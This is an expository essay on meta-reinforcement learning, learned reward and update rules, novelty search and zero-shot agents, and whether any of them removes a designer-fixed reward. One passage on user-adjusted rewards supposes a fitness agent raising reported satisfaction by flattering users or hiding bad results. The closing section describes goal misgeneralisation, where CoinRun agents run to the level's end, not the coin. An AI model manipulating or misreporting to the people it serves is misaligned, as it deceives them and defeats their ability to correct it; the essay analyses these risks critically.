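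A designer can also specify a goal without using a single number. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists other ways to specify goals, several of which can express things that a Markov reward can't. They include explicit limits on average costs, strict orders of priority, and logical formulas about what should happen over time. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan advise researchers to stay open to such alternatives and to know what they give up when they write a reward function, but they don't recommend abandoning rewards. Any of these alternatives would replace the reward with another standard that a designer has to specify.

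### Whether the restatement is trivial

Someone who believes that training on many tasks removes the fixed reward can reply that combining all the rewards into one function only changes the notation. Any set of reward functions can be combined by making the task an input, so the existence of a combined function doesn't limit what the agent may come to pursue.

Bowling and colleagues acknowledge a similar triviality in the reward hypothesis. If preferences meet just the first four conditions, the hypothesis holds "trivially", because one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings:

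$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here the new step $t$ comes after the history $h$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so maximising them achieves the goal. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires the fifth condition.

The reply is right about the agent. Knowing that an agent's training maximised one function doesn't tell us how narrow or flexible the agent is. DeepMind's AdA, for example, pursued whichever XLand goal it received as input. The reward function also doesn't determine what an agent will pursue in new situations. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained went to the corner, even though only the cheese had ever earned it a reward.

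But the reply doesn't show that training can work without a scoring rule. Abel and Ho separate the two issues by comparing a reward function to a sentence, and its ranking of policies to the sentence's meaning. Different reward functions can rank policies the same way, just as different sentences can have the same meaning. For example, a designer can add a bonus for each move toward the mark and a matching penalty for each move away from it without changing the robot's best policy.

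On this view, it hardly matters whether a designer writes one reward function or a million, because that is a difference in wording. The ranking of policies by outer score stays fixed either way. In the example with tasks A and B, the ranking puts going right above going left, but a reward of 1 instead of 10 in task B would have reversed that order when A was three times as common. Training on many tasks can make the ranking favour agents that pursue many different goals, but the ranking still comes from the designer's rewards and weights.

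## Learning the reward or the learning rule, and searching without an objective

In the methods described so far, people supply the task rewards, or a generator that produces them, and decide how to average the results. Some researchers have tried to automate more of the process. They let the outer loop design the agent's reward or learning rule, or they drop the objective and keep whatever is new or good enough. All these approaches still need a criterion for which results to keep, and whether they do without a fixed reward depends on where that criterion comes from.

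### Rewards adjusted by the outer loop

A reward specifies what the designer wants and guides the agent while it learns, but the best reward for one purpose may not be the best for the other. On the robot's floor, a reward of 1 for entering the marked square specifies the task perfectly but guides the robot poorly, because every move earns 0 until the robot reaches the mark by chance. A small bonus for each new square would get the robot there sooner, even though the designer doesn't care how many squares it visits.

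In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat reward design as a search problem. In their optimal-reward framework, the designer judges an agent by the task reward, but the agent trains on a different reward. An outer loop searches for the training reward that leads to the highest task reward. They tested every candidate reward, which limited them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

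Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced this search with a gradient. Their learned reward $r_\eta$ is a recurrent network with weights $\eta$. Each lifetime starts with a new task and an agent with random weights $\theta_0$, which then learns by ordinary policy-gradient updates:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \alpha \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_i)$$

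Here $J_\eta$ is the expected return of an episode under the learned reward. The outer loop adjusts $\eta$ to raise a different quantity, the sum of the task rewards $r_t$ over the whole lifetime:

$$\mathcal{J}(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The learned reward does not appear in this sum. It affects the outer score only by changing what the agent learns, so the gradient has to pass through the agent's updates.

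The two-armed slot machine shows how this works. Take the one-weight policy from the MAML example, which pulls the left arm with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and starts at $\theta = 0$. The learned reward is $\eta$ for pulling left and 0 for pulling right, so its expected value is $\eta p$. The slope of this value with respect to $\theta$ is $\eta p(1 - p)$, or $\eta/4$ at the start. With a step size of 4, one update moves the agent's weight to $\theta' = \eta$. If the left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0, the agent's next pull earns $1/(1 + e^{-\theta'})$ on average. By the chain rule,

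$$\frac{d\mathcal{J}}{d\eta} = \frac{d\mathcal{J}}{d\theta'} \cdot \frac{d\theta'}{d\eta} = 0.25 \times 1$$

at $\eta = 0$. The slope is positive, so the outer loop raises the bonus for pulling left.

In tasks where the right arm gives the reward, the slope is $-0.25$. If both kinds of task are equally common, the slopes cancel and the outer loop learns nothing. A learned reward with memory can avoid this by giving different bonuses depending on whether pulling the left arm earlier produced a task reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the reward network the agent's whole history in the current lifetime, including past task rewards. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to backpropagate through, so they backpropagate through a limited number at a time and use a second network to estimate the task reward still to come.

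### What the learned rewards captured

Zheng and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The learned reward drew the agent to unvisited places until it found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration. Two hand-designed curiosity bonuses kept drawing the agent elsewhere even after it had found the goal.

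In another world, the agent could collect one of three objects, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always takes C earns 0.25 an episode on average. One that tries A and C once each and then keeps taking the better one can earn about 0.40 an episode from then on. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It led the agent to A and C in the first two episodes and then to whichever had been worth more, and it discouraged the agent from collecting B throughout.

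The method also worked on tasks that changed within a lifetime. In one version of the three-object world, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the object the agent currently favoured turned negative. The agent's choices became more random, and it recovered quickly after the swap. The outer loop had learned when the swaps happened, so the reward would probably turn negative at the wrong time if they followed a different schedule.

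The learned reward could also train agents unlike those it had been developed with. It still worked when Zheng and colleagues added diagonal moves or reversed the agent's controls, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. It also worked for agents that used Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. RL² and MAML did badly with reversed controls because they had learned how to act rather than what to achieve. But with the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward, because its agent already knew how to move around and did not start from random weights.

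The reward that trains the agent in these experiments is not fixed, and no person wrote it. But the task reward is still the measure of success, and the learned reward needs it as an input in every new lifetime. An earlier version of the method, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), similarly used changes in game score as the task reward in Atari games.

### Learned shaping that leaves the task alone

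A learned reward can conflict with the task reward, because an agent that maximises one may do badly on the other. *Reward shaping* of a particular form rules this out. It keeps the task reward and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where the *potential* $\Phi$ gives every state a number. Over an episode, the discounted additions cancel except for the first and last terms. If the potential is 0 at the end, they add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

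Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, used the outer loop to learn a potential for a whole task distribution. The target for each state's potential was the best return achievable from that state. On the robot's floor, these returns are the values given earlier, which fall from 1 next to the mark to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. Shaping adds $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$ to the reward for a correct move from the square worth 0.81 to the one worth 0.9, and $0.9 \times 0.73 - 0.81$, or about −0.15, for a move the wrong way. The robot can therefore tell a good move from a bad one without waiting to see whether it reaches the mark.

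Calculating this potential exactly would amount to solving much of the task in advance, so Zou and colleagues estimated it from other tasks. They trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 40 new ones. Agents learned faster with the learned potential than with a standard hand-designed one based on the distance to the goal. The method also worked on balancing poles of different lengths and on new levels of a platform game. The potential depends only on the state, so one learned on tasks with discrete controls could help an agent with continuous controls. But Zou and colleagues expect it to generalise poorly across very different tasks, such as pushing and pressing with a robot hand.

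This method changes the agent's goal the least. It automates the guidance and, by design, preserves the task reward's ranking of the top policies.

### From hand-written to learned learning rules

A meta-learner can also keep the task rewards and learn how to update an agent in response to them. *Learned Policy Gradient*, or LPG, was an early attempt to learn the complete update rule. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, represented the rule as a recurrent network with weights $\eta$. At each step of a recorded stretch of experience, the network takes in

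$$x_t = [\,r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),\; y_\theta(s_t),\; y_\theta(s_{t+1})\,]$$

Here $d_t$ marks the end of an episode and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action the agent took. The vector $y_\theta(s)$ contains 30 numbers that the agent outputs for each state, with no meaning assigned in advance. The network works backwards through the experience and produces two targets. The number $\hat{\pi}$ determines how far to raise or lower the probability of the action, and $\hat{y}$ is what the agent should have output for the state. The agent's weights then move in the direction

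$$\Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat{\pi} - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{KL}(y_\theta(s) \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between the agent's output and its target.

The outer loop changes $\eta$ to raise the return that agents achieve after learning with the rule. The gradient passes through the agent's updates, as it does for a learned reward. The rule never receives the observation itself or which action the agent took, so it can train agents with any type of observation or set of actions.

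The training set contained only 15 toy environments, mostly small grids, but the rule still learned its own equivalent of the value function. Oh, Hessel and colleagues could recover the true values of states from the 30 numbers, including values for discount factors the agent had not used. Agents trained from scratch with the rule exceeded human scores on 14 Atari games. They did worse overall than agents using A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. A person also still had to choose settings such as the learning rate for each new environment. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) later used an automatic curriculum of grid worlds to make LPG generalise better.

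### DiscoRL

DeepMind's DiscoRL applies the same idea on a much larger scale. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes its "meta-network", which takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. Some of the predictions have a standard meaning, such as the value of an action, and the rest acquire their meaning during training. Hundreds of agents learn at once, each in its own environment but all with the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network to improve their performance.

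The rule Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games. On those games, new agents using it outperformed agents using existing rules. Because the rule had been developed on the same games, tests on unseen benchmarks are more informative. Disco57 also worked well in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and in the three-dimensional worlds of DMLab-30, which have different observations and controls from Atari. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues then added the environments from both benchmarks to the training set and trained a new rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three further benchmarks: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the puzzle Sokoban.

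They report that the rules improved with more experience and as the training environments grew in number, diversity and complexity. Going from 57 to 103 environments changed several of these factors at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number alone. XLand has a similar problem, because more tasks did not necessarily mean a wider range of tasks.

The experiments are strong evidence that a learned rule can replace one that experts spent years designing, but they are not evidence that agents can learn without a reward. DiscoRL takes in each environment's reward at every step, and the outer loop evaluates the rule by how much reward the agents earn. One rule can serve 103 environments partly because each environment supplies its own reward.

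### Random rewards for training the rule

People designed all 103 of those games. In *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent researcher tried to train a DiscoRL-style rule on games whose rules and rewards come from random neural networks. A network with random weights selects a "correct" action in each state, and a second random network scores the next state. The reward is

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \ne \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

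where $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$ is the network that selects the correct action and $f$ is the one that scores the state. Nobody decided what these games should be about. Gaspard trained the rule on sixteen of them for about 225 million steps, then used it to train new agents on six games made by people. The table gives average scores for five agents per method, where higher is better. DQN is a standard hand-designed algorithm.

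| Game | Rule before training | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Training on random rewards improved the rule on every game, but the rule never matched DQN. In Space Invaders, three of the agents that used the trained rule came close to DQN, and the other two did worse than agents that used the untrained rule. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games. These agents had small networks and far less experience than DeepMind's, so the comparison doesn't contradict the results on Atari, but it shows that the advantage of a learned rule depends on the conditions.

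Gaspard's experiment goes further than DiscoRL towards removing hand-written rewards, because a person wrote only the recipe for generating them. The recipe still matters a great deal. It rewards the agent at every step, which may be why the rule was slow to learn Acrobot, where an agent must build momentum before it benefits. Gaspard also kept only games in which an existing algorithm could learn to beat simple patterns of action, which is another human judgement about which games are worth learning from.

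### What learned rules cost

Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, according to Gaspard. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared methods that use less compute to find parts of a learning algorithm. They trained neural networks to act as learning rules, copied the behaviour of those networks into other networks or short formulas, and asked OpenAI's language model o3-mini to propose rules as code.

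Training a network directly needed the most experience and produced rules that were hard to interpret, but it was the only approach that handled many inputs well. The language model needed to test far fewer candidates and explained each one. Its rules for one part of PPO did worse than the others on the training environments but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. The language model failed badly when a rule had to combine many unfamiliar inputs, and it always needed a good existing algorithm to start from. Copying a trained network into another of the same size sometimes improved generalisation without additional experience. Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once because of the expense, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

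All these methods choose between rules by the return that agents earn using them. This includes the evolutionary method, whose "fitness" is usually an agent's final return.

Learned rules may also depend on conditions shared by their training environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of how Disco103, which was developed in single-agent environments, performs with a teammate that is also learning. The teammate's changing behaviour makes the environment non-stationary for the agent.

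### Letting users adjust the reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose moving the standard of success out of the designer's code in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that the world already contains many measurable signals that could serve as rewards, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. A neural network would select and combine these signals according to what the user wants. If someone asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user would report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

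In a simple version, the reward is $r = w_1 x_{\text{steps}} + w_2 x_{\text{sleep}}$. If the agent persuades the user to walk at midnight and the user complains of being tired, the system lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$. The agent learns from plentiful measurements of steps and sleep, and the system uses the occasional complaints to adjust how much each measurement counts.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below. It has the same structure as a learned reward, with user satisfaction in place of the lifetime's task rewards. The reward that trains the agent can change at any time and differ between users, so it is much less fixed than a reward function written in advance. But the rule that the reward should change to satisfy the user stays fixed.

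They argue that this makes mistakes easier to correct, because people can object before an agent has pursued a bad measure too far. This works only if users notice the harm and the agent doesn't influence their reports. A fitness coach could raise reported satisfaction by flattering users or hiding bad results. Sutton and Barto's textbook puts the reward calculation outside the agent's control for this reason, but a user who talks to the agent every day is only partly outside its control. The proposal includes no experiment testing how well the correction would work.

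### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley dropped the objective from the search. They argue that measuring progress towards a goal can be misleading. In a maze, for example, a dead end may lie close to the exit. A search that favours robots for getting near the exit will select those that get stuck in the dead end over those that start along the correct route, which first leads away from the exit.

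Their *novelty search*, described in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), favours robots for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, \mu_i)$$

If $k = 2$ and the two nearest earlier robots ended 3 and 5 squares away, the novelty is 4. If two robots in the archive ended on the same square, a new robot that ends there has a novelty of 0. The next generation inherits the networks of the most novel robots, with small random changes. On a hard maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit found it in 3.

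There is a good case that the search has no fixed reward to maximise, because no behaviour stays the best. Each one loses value as others copy it. The method also gives the exit no more weight than any other unexplored place, so it can't get stuck by heading for the exit too directly.

A critic can argue that novelty search has a fixed reward too, using the same argument that turned many reward functions into one. If the archive is an extra input to $\rho$, the formula is the same throughout the search. This is correct, but it proves less than it does for the outer score, because the fixed formula doesn't give novelty search a fixed target. Training raises the average outer score over a whole lifetime, whereas novelty search picks the most novel behaviours at each moment and has no running total to raise.

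In novelty search, people choose what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley described a robot's behaviour by where it ended up, so the search had to produce robots that could get through the maze. If they had described it by the direction the robot faced at the end, robots could have become novel by turning on the spot. The maze's outer wall also helped. When Lehman and Stanley opened it, most runs failed to find the exit, since the robots could find endless new places outside. Someone also had to specify the exit to recognise success, although this test did not guide the search.

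### Good enough to reproduce

A search with a *minimal criterion* lets any candidate that passes a test reproduce. It has no target and does not rank candidates, so passing by a wide margin brings no advantage. Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley used this idea in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) to evolve mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes became larger and more complex, although the method did not score them for complexity.

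Such a test still selects for designs that pass more often, and this selection can be strong. Suppose one design passes 90% of the time and another 60%, and all that pass leave the same number of offspring. The first design then multiplies 1.5 times as fast, so if the two start in equal numbers, it makes up 98% of the population after ten generations.

*POET* (2019) combines a minimal criterion with a search for novelty. It pairs two-legged simulated walkers with obstacle courses, and makes new courses by altering the stumps, gaps and slopes of existing ones. A new course enters the population only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and the most novel courses have priority. POET also tries walkers on each other's courses, because a gait that developed on one course may work well on another. It solved courses on which training a walker from scratch failed.

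POET's list of courses has no planned end, but the walkers learn from an ordinary reward that is fixed across all courses. They earn points for moving forward and lose points for falling and for using too much force. The designer also chose the limits of "too easy" and "too hard" and the features by which courses can differ.

### The comparison with natural selection

People who favour open-ended search often point to natural selection, which produced animals that learn, although nobody wrote a reward function for them. This resembles learning a reward in some ways, because evolution shapes inherited drives such as hunger and pain over many lifetimes, and each animal learns from these drives within its own. An animal looks for food without caring how many descendants it will have. Its drives can also become harmful in new conditions. For example, a taste for sugar that helped people's ancestors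 can lead to overeating where sugar is cheap.

Reproduction need not act as an outer score that ranks the types within a species, just as evolution doesn't rank grass above grasshoppers. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated ones. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, so none is best.

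A simple model shows that selection of this kind need not maximise anything. Suppose male lizards meet in random pairs, where a winner gets 1, a loser gets 0, and two males of the same type get 0.5 each. The payoffs in each meeting add up to 1, so the average is always 0.5, whatever the mix of types. Selection keeps changing the mix, but the population's average success never rises. A lizard's success is still a single function of its own type and everyone else's, just as novelty is a function of behaviour and the archive, but here the function isn't an objective of the process.

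Natural selection is therefore an example of adaptation without a fixed reward or a designer's score, but this doesn't show that the artificial methods are too. In nature, failing to reproduce removes an organism without anyone judging it. In novelty search, a person decides which differences count, and in POET a person writes the reward for walking and the filter for courses. Organisms are also a large part of each other's environment and keep changing it, while POET's courses can vary only in the features its designers provided.

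An engineer could imitate natural selection more closely by letting programs compete for memory and processing time, with no test except whether they persist. But the programs that persisted would not need to do anything the engineer wanted, and if the engineer kept only the useful ones, usefulness would become part of the test.

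## How an agent can know what to aim for in a new task

Whether people write the task rewards or an algorithm generates them, an agent in a new task has to find out which reward applies. It can do so using *goal information*, which is any observation that is more probable under some goals than under others. When the robot bumps into a wall, it learns about the layout of the floor but nothing about the location of the mark it has to reach, unless marks tend to lie near walls.

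### Five sources of goal information

| Source | On the robot's floor | What the person deploying the agent must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards | A sensor reports 1 when the robot enters the marked square | A working measure of success in the new task, and time for failed attempts |
| Encoded goal | The coordinates of the mark | A goal that fits the code used in training |
| Instruction | "Go to the square by the window" | Clear wording, and an agent that understands it |
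| Demonstration | A person drives the robot to the mark | Someone who can already do the task |
| Convention | Marks have always been red | An environment that follows the same convention as training |

Observed rewards can lead an agent to a goal that nobody can describe, but they require a way to measure success wherever the agent works. A simulator does this automatically, while a real kitchen has no built-in signal that the table is clean.

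An agent given an encoded goal doesn't have to search for it, but the encoding limits what a user can ask for. The six numbers that encode AdA's goal can specify a relation between two objects, for example, but not how long the relation should last. Instructions can express far more goals but are easier to misread. Demonstrations can be ambiguous too. If a person drives a robot to a mark in the top right corner, the robot can't tell whether the goal is the mark or the corner. A second demonstration with the mark elsewhere would resolve the ambiguity.

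Conventions require no effort from the user, so it is easy to rely on them without noticing. An agent that has always found its reward at the right-hand end of a level may treat "go right" as the goal.

The agent must have learned during training what the signal means, even when the signal is a reward. Kwon and colleagues found that several language models did about as well with false rewards in their context as with true ones.

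### When nothing reveals the goal

Suppose that all tasks have the same dynamics and that the agent never gets any goal information. Let $p(g)$ be the probability of goal $g$ in training and $R_g$ its reward function. The agent's behaviour can't depend on the goal, so the expected return over all tasks is

$$\sum_g p(g)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_g(s_t, a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_g p(g)\,R_g(s,a)$$

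The best policy is the one that maximises $\bar R$, the average of the training rewards.

Suppose the mark lies in corner A in 50% of training tasks, in corner B in 30% and in corner C in 20%. The robot can visit one corner per episode and has ten episodes. If it observes its rewards, it tries the corners in that order until it finds the mark, and earns $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 8 = 9.3$ on average. Without any goal information, it goes to corner A every time and earns 5 on average. If someone then uses the robot without goal information in a building where the mark is always in corner C, it earns nothing, however long it runs. Hiding the reward signal is not enough to remove all goal information. If the episode ended whenever the robot reached the mark, the robot could infer the mark's location from the ending.

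If an agent can't tell its tasks apart, its best policy overall may not be the best one for any of them. Suppose going left earns 1 in half the tasks and nothing in the rest, going right does the reverse, and staying in the middle earns 0.6 in all of them. The agent should stay in the middle, although this is never the best action for the task it is in. Grigsby and colleagues say that training such an agent produces an average policy, which is generally not optimal for any specific task.

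If the dynamics differ between tasks, the agent can still learn about them, and they may carry goal information. If marks on icy floors always lie in the left half, a robot that feels ice should search there. The average then covers only the goals that remain possible:

$$\bar R_d(s,a) = \sum_g p(g \mid d)\,R_g(s,a)$$

where $d$ stands for the dynamics the agent has identified.

Training on many tasks does not remove the need for a fixed reward if the agent has no information about which goal applies. Even if a designer trains the agent on a million reward functions, it acts only on their average, which the designer fixed in training.

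### Adapting without rewards when the goal stays the same

Missing rewards do little harm if every task has the same goal. Ada and Ugur (2024), in *Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, consider robots that receive no reward after deployment and whose dynamics change, for instance because a sensor develops a fault. In one experiment, an agent controls a point that starts at (0, 0) and has to reach (1, 0), but a hidden force field rotates all its moves by the same angle. If the angle is 90°, a move to the right takes the point up. That one move is enough to show that the agent should steer down to go right.

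Their method, UMCNP, builds on an earlier one called NoRML, which changes MAML's inner loop so that it needs no reward. The adapted weights are

$$\phi = \theta + \theta_{\text{offset}} + \alpha \sum A_\psi(s, a, s')\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The learned function $A_\psi$ scores each observed move from $s$ to $s'$ and replaces the reward. The outer loop trains it, together with $\theta$ and an offset shared by all tasks, to maximize the real reward the adapted policy earns. UMCNP adds a network that uses a few observed moves to predict the effects of actions. The agent makes one real attempt, simulates 24 more with the network, and adapts using all 25.

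With this method the point scored −1.02 on average, where 0 would be perfect. NoRML scored −11.49 after one real attempt and −1.20 after 25. On a pole-balancing task with a biased angle sensor, UMCNP scored 424 after observing only five moves, compared with 145 for NoRML. UMCNP's advantage on a simulated walker was small, at 1,845 to NoRML's 1,609, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

Ada and Ugur use rewards only in the first phase of training. The agent doesn't need them later because $A_\psi$ already contains the information it needs about the goal. If someone moved the target to (−1, 0), the point would observe the same effects of its actions and would still go to (1, 0). The method therefore needs no reward signal after deployment, but the agent still pursues the goal set by the fixed reward during training.

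### Training on rewards that nobody wrote

In *unsupervised* meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains without task rewards. It practises on reward functions that the training program generates, and first receives a task reward in the test task.

*Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Allan Jabri and colleagues, 2019) shows how an agent can get training tasks from camera images without hand-written rewards. A model sorts the agent's recorded behaviour into groups, and each group becomes a task in which the agent earns reward for observations typical of that group. The agent meta-trains on these tasks, which changes how it behaves, and the program then updates the groups. In navigation and object manipulation, what the agent learned transferred to tasks with hand-written rewards and made later meta-training on such tasks more efficient.

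Nobody wrote the training rewards in this study, but people did design the rewards for the test tasks. The invented tasks also depend on what the agent does and on how the model groups that behavior. If the agent never picks up an object while practicing, none of these tasks will reward it for doing so.

### Choosing a policy after training

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a family of policies for many possible rewards without training on task rewards. A reward function is later used to select one of these policies. Grigsby and colleagues call such agents behaviour foundation models.

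The agent first learns to describe each state by a list of features $\phi(s)$. Every vector $z$ of the same length then defines a reward, $r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$, and the agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ for each of them. To judge actions, it learns successor features $\psi(s, a, z)$, as in the method that Lehnert and colleagues tested, but for the whole family of policies instead of just one. The value of an action is again a product:

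$$Q(s, a, z) = \psi(s, a, z)^\top z$$

When a new task arrives, the program takes states $s_i$ with known rewards $r_i$ and finds the vector that fits them best:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2$$

The agent then follows $\pi(a \mid s, z^*)$ with no further training, which is why the method is called "zero-shot". The method usually still needs a large set of states labelled with rewards before it starts.

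Suppose a robot has just two features, its position from left to right and its position from bottom to top, each between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 along the top wall and 0 along the bottom, the best fit is $z = (0, 1)$, and the robot goes up. Suppose instead that the reward is 1 at the centre and 0 in all four corners. The best fit to these five points is $z = (1/7, 1/7)$, which predicts a reward of 0.14 at the centre and 0.29 in the top right corner, so the robot goes to that corner. No choice of $z$ can make the centre the best place, because a weighted sum of the two positions is always highest at an edge or in a corner.

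Real systems learn hundreds of features, so they can represent far more rewards. But these features, which the agent can learn without any reward, still limit which rewards it can pursue later.

### Combining zero-shot and meta-reinforcement learning

Zero-shot agents can handle new rewards in a familiar environment, while meta-trained agents can handle new environments but depend on the rewards they trained with. On the ColorGrid problem, Grigsby and colleagues found that a standard zero-shot agent adapted to new rewards in a single layout but failed when trained on several. Their method, MetaBFM, combines the two approaches.

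MetaBFM makes three changes to the zero-shot agent. It adds the component described earlier, which infers the dynamics from recent experience. The agent also finds its own reward data by trying things out in the new task, using a technique from earlier work, and updates its estimate of $z$ as it goes. Finally, it learns a second estimate of action values, $Q_R$, from a mixture of two rewards,

$$(1 - \beta)\,r_{\text{curiosity}} + \beta\,r_{\text{task}}$$

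and trains its policy to maximise

$$(1 - \alpha)\,Q(s, a, z) + \alpha\,Q_R$$

During training, the program varies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and shows them to the agent. After training, a person can set them to choose how the agent behaves. With both at 0, it acts as a zero-shot agent, and with both at 1, as an ordinary meta-trained agent. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, it explores out of curiosity, which can uncover rewards that help it estimate $z$.

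In one test, a point had to find a goal on a circle while an unknown wind pushed it off course. Training left out all goals in one quarter of the circle. On new tasks with goals in the other three quarters, MetaBFM nearly matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning. When the goal was in the missing quarter, MetaBFM's zero-shot mode did much better than the ordinary agent. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although each training lifetime had lasted only three.

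Another test used a simulated two-legged walker with 10,000 variations of its body and surroundings, such as the length of its feet and the friction of the ground. The only task reward in training was for walking forward. The ordinary agent could not follow new rewards for crouching, walking in a crouch or walking backward, but MetaBFM's zero-shot mode improved at all three over 30 episodes. The zero-shot mode was noticeably weaker at walking forward than the mode trained on task rewards.

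On Meta-World's ML45 benchmark, MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training types of task, but in both modes its success rate on the five new types was close to zero. Grigsby and colleagues then replaced every task's reward with a simple one for moving the gripper to a hidden point. The zero-shot mode improved steadily at this in all 50 environments, while the other modes stayed near chance. They had chosen the hidden points from places the agent had reached while exploring, so the test required a new goal but no new skill. They ran the Meta-World training only once and started it with recordings from agents that had trained on task rewards, so the agent's experience was not reward-free.

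The methods differ in where the reward enters.

| Method | Rewards in training | Rewards in a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning | Task rewards | Usually observed by the agent |
| UMCNP | One task reward shared by all tasks | None |
| Unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning | Invented by the training program | Observed by the agent |
| Zero-shot reinforcement learning | Defined by learned features | Select a policy, usually from labelled data |
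| MetaBFM | Defined by learned features, plus curiosity and any available task rewards | Observed by the agent, which uses them according to its mode |

Only UMCNP works without a reward in the new task, and only because the goal never changes. The other methods reduce the need to anticipate every goal in training, but the user still has to supply a reward later. With MetaBFM, someone must also judge whether the new task is close enough to the training tasks to use the mode trained on task rewards. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that this judgment may require validation tasks or an automatic rule.

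### Pursuing the wrong goal competently

An agent can also misread the goal information it has. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the right one in training. For example, Langosco and colleagues' agents went to the corner of the maze instead of the cheese.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, the platform game mentioned earlier. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in training always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

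"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable to distinguish the two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to those values. The agent had therefore learned two wrong goals, moving right in its actions and reaching the wall in its reward estimates.

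The coin did slightly affect the agents' behavior. Some agents pick it up by accident on their way to the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end picked it up slightly more often than that. As mentioned earlier, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped, and doing so in more levels helped more.

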